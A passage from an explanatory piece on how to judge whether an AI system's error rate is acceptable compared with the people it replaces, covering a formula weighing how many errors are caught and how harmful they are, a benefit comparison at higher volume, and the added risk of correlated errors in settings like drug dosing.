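The uncaught-error formula also gives the highest error rate at which an AI system does no more harm than the people it replaces:

human error rate × (1 − share of human errors caught)/(1 − share of AI errors caught) ÷ relative harm,

where relative harm is the average harm from an uncaught AI error divided by the average harm from an uncaught human one. The table again assumes that people err 5 percent of the time and reviewers catch 60 percent of their errors.

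| Share of AI errors caught | Harm per uncaught AI error, compared with a human one | Highest AI error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Same | 5% |
| 20% | Same | 2.5% |
| 20% | Double | 1.25% |
| 20% | Half | 5% |
| 90% | Same | 20% |

Parity in error rates is the right standard when AI errors are as easy to catch and as harmful as human ones, or when differences in ease and harm cancel out. If AI errors are harder to catch or more harmful, the AI has to err less often than people. A lower standard is reasonable when an easy check catches nearly all of the AI's errors. For example, software can catch citations to court cases that don't exist.

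The formula should use the error rate of the people the system would replace. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) also asks whether a system must pass for every relevant group of people. A hospital shouldn't combine results for groups whose error rates differ widely.

If people would have handled every case anyway, doubling the number of cases doesn't change which option is better, because uncaught errors double for both, from 200 to 400 for people and from 240 to 480 for the AI. But a cheap system may handle cases that people would never have reached. Suppose people can handle only 10,000 cases, while the AI handles 20,000. After checking, the AI gets 9,720 more cases right (19,520 compared with 9,800) and lets through 280 more errors (480 compared with 200). If each correct result brings one unit of benefit, the AI does more good overall as long as each uncaught error does less than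 about 35 units of harm (9,720 ÷ 280). A less accurate system could therefore be worthwhile for translating public notices that nobody would otherwise translate, but not for approving surgery.

Correlated errors can make a system unacceptable even when its average error rate is acceptable. Suppose the 10,000 cases are a month's work, each uncaught error sends someone to hospital, and the hospital can treat 300 such patients a month. If the AI's errors are independent, the monthly total will usually be between about 210 and 270, and the hospital can treat everyone. If a shared fault instead causes 4,800 errors in one month out of 20 and none in the others, the average is still 240 a month, but in the bad month 4,500 people can't get treatment.

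Shared faults are easier to correct than separate ones because, once someone finds the cause, the operator can search its records for every affected case and fix the system for everyone. A manager with 1,000 careless clerks has to find and correct their mistakes separately. Correlated errors are therefore less worrying for tax refunds, which an agency can repay, than for drug doses. For doses, a hospital needs a limit on errors in the worst month as well as on the average, and a way to stop the system before one fault reaches thousands of patients.
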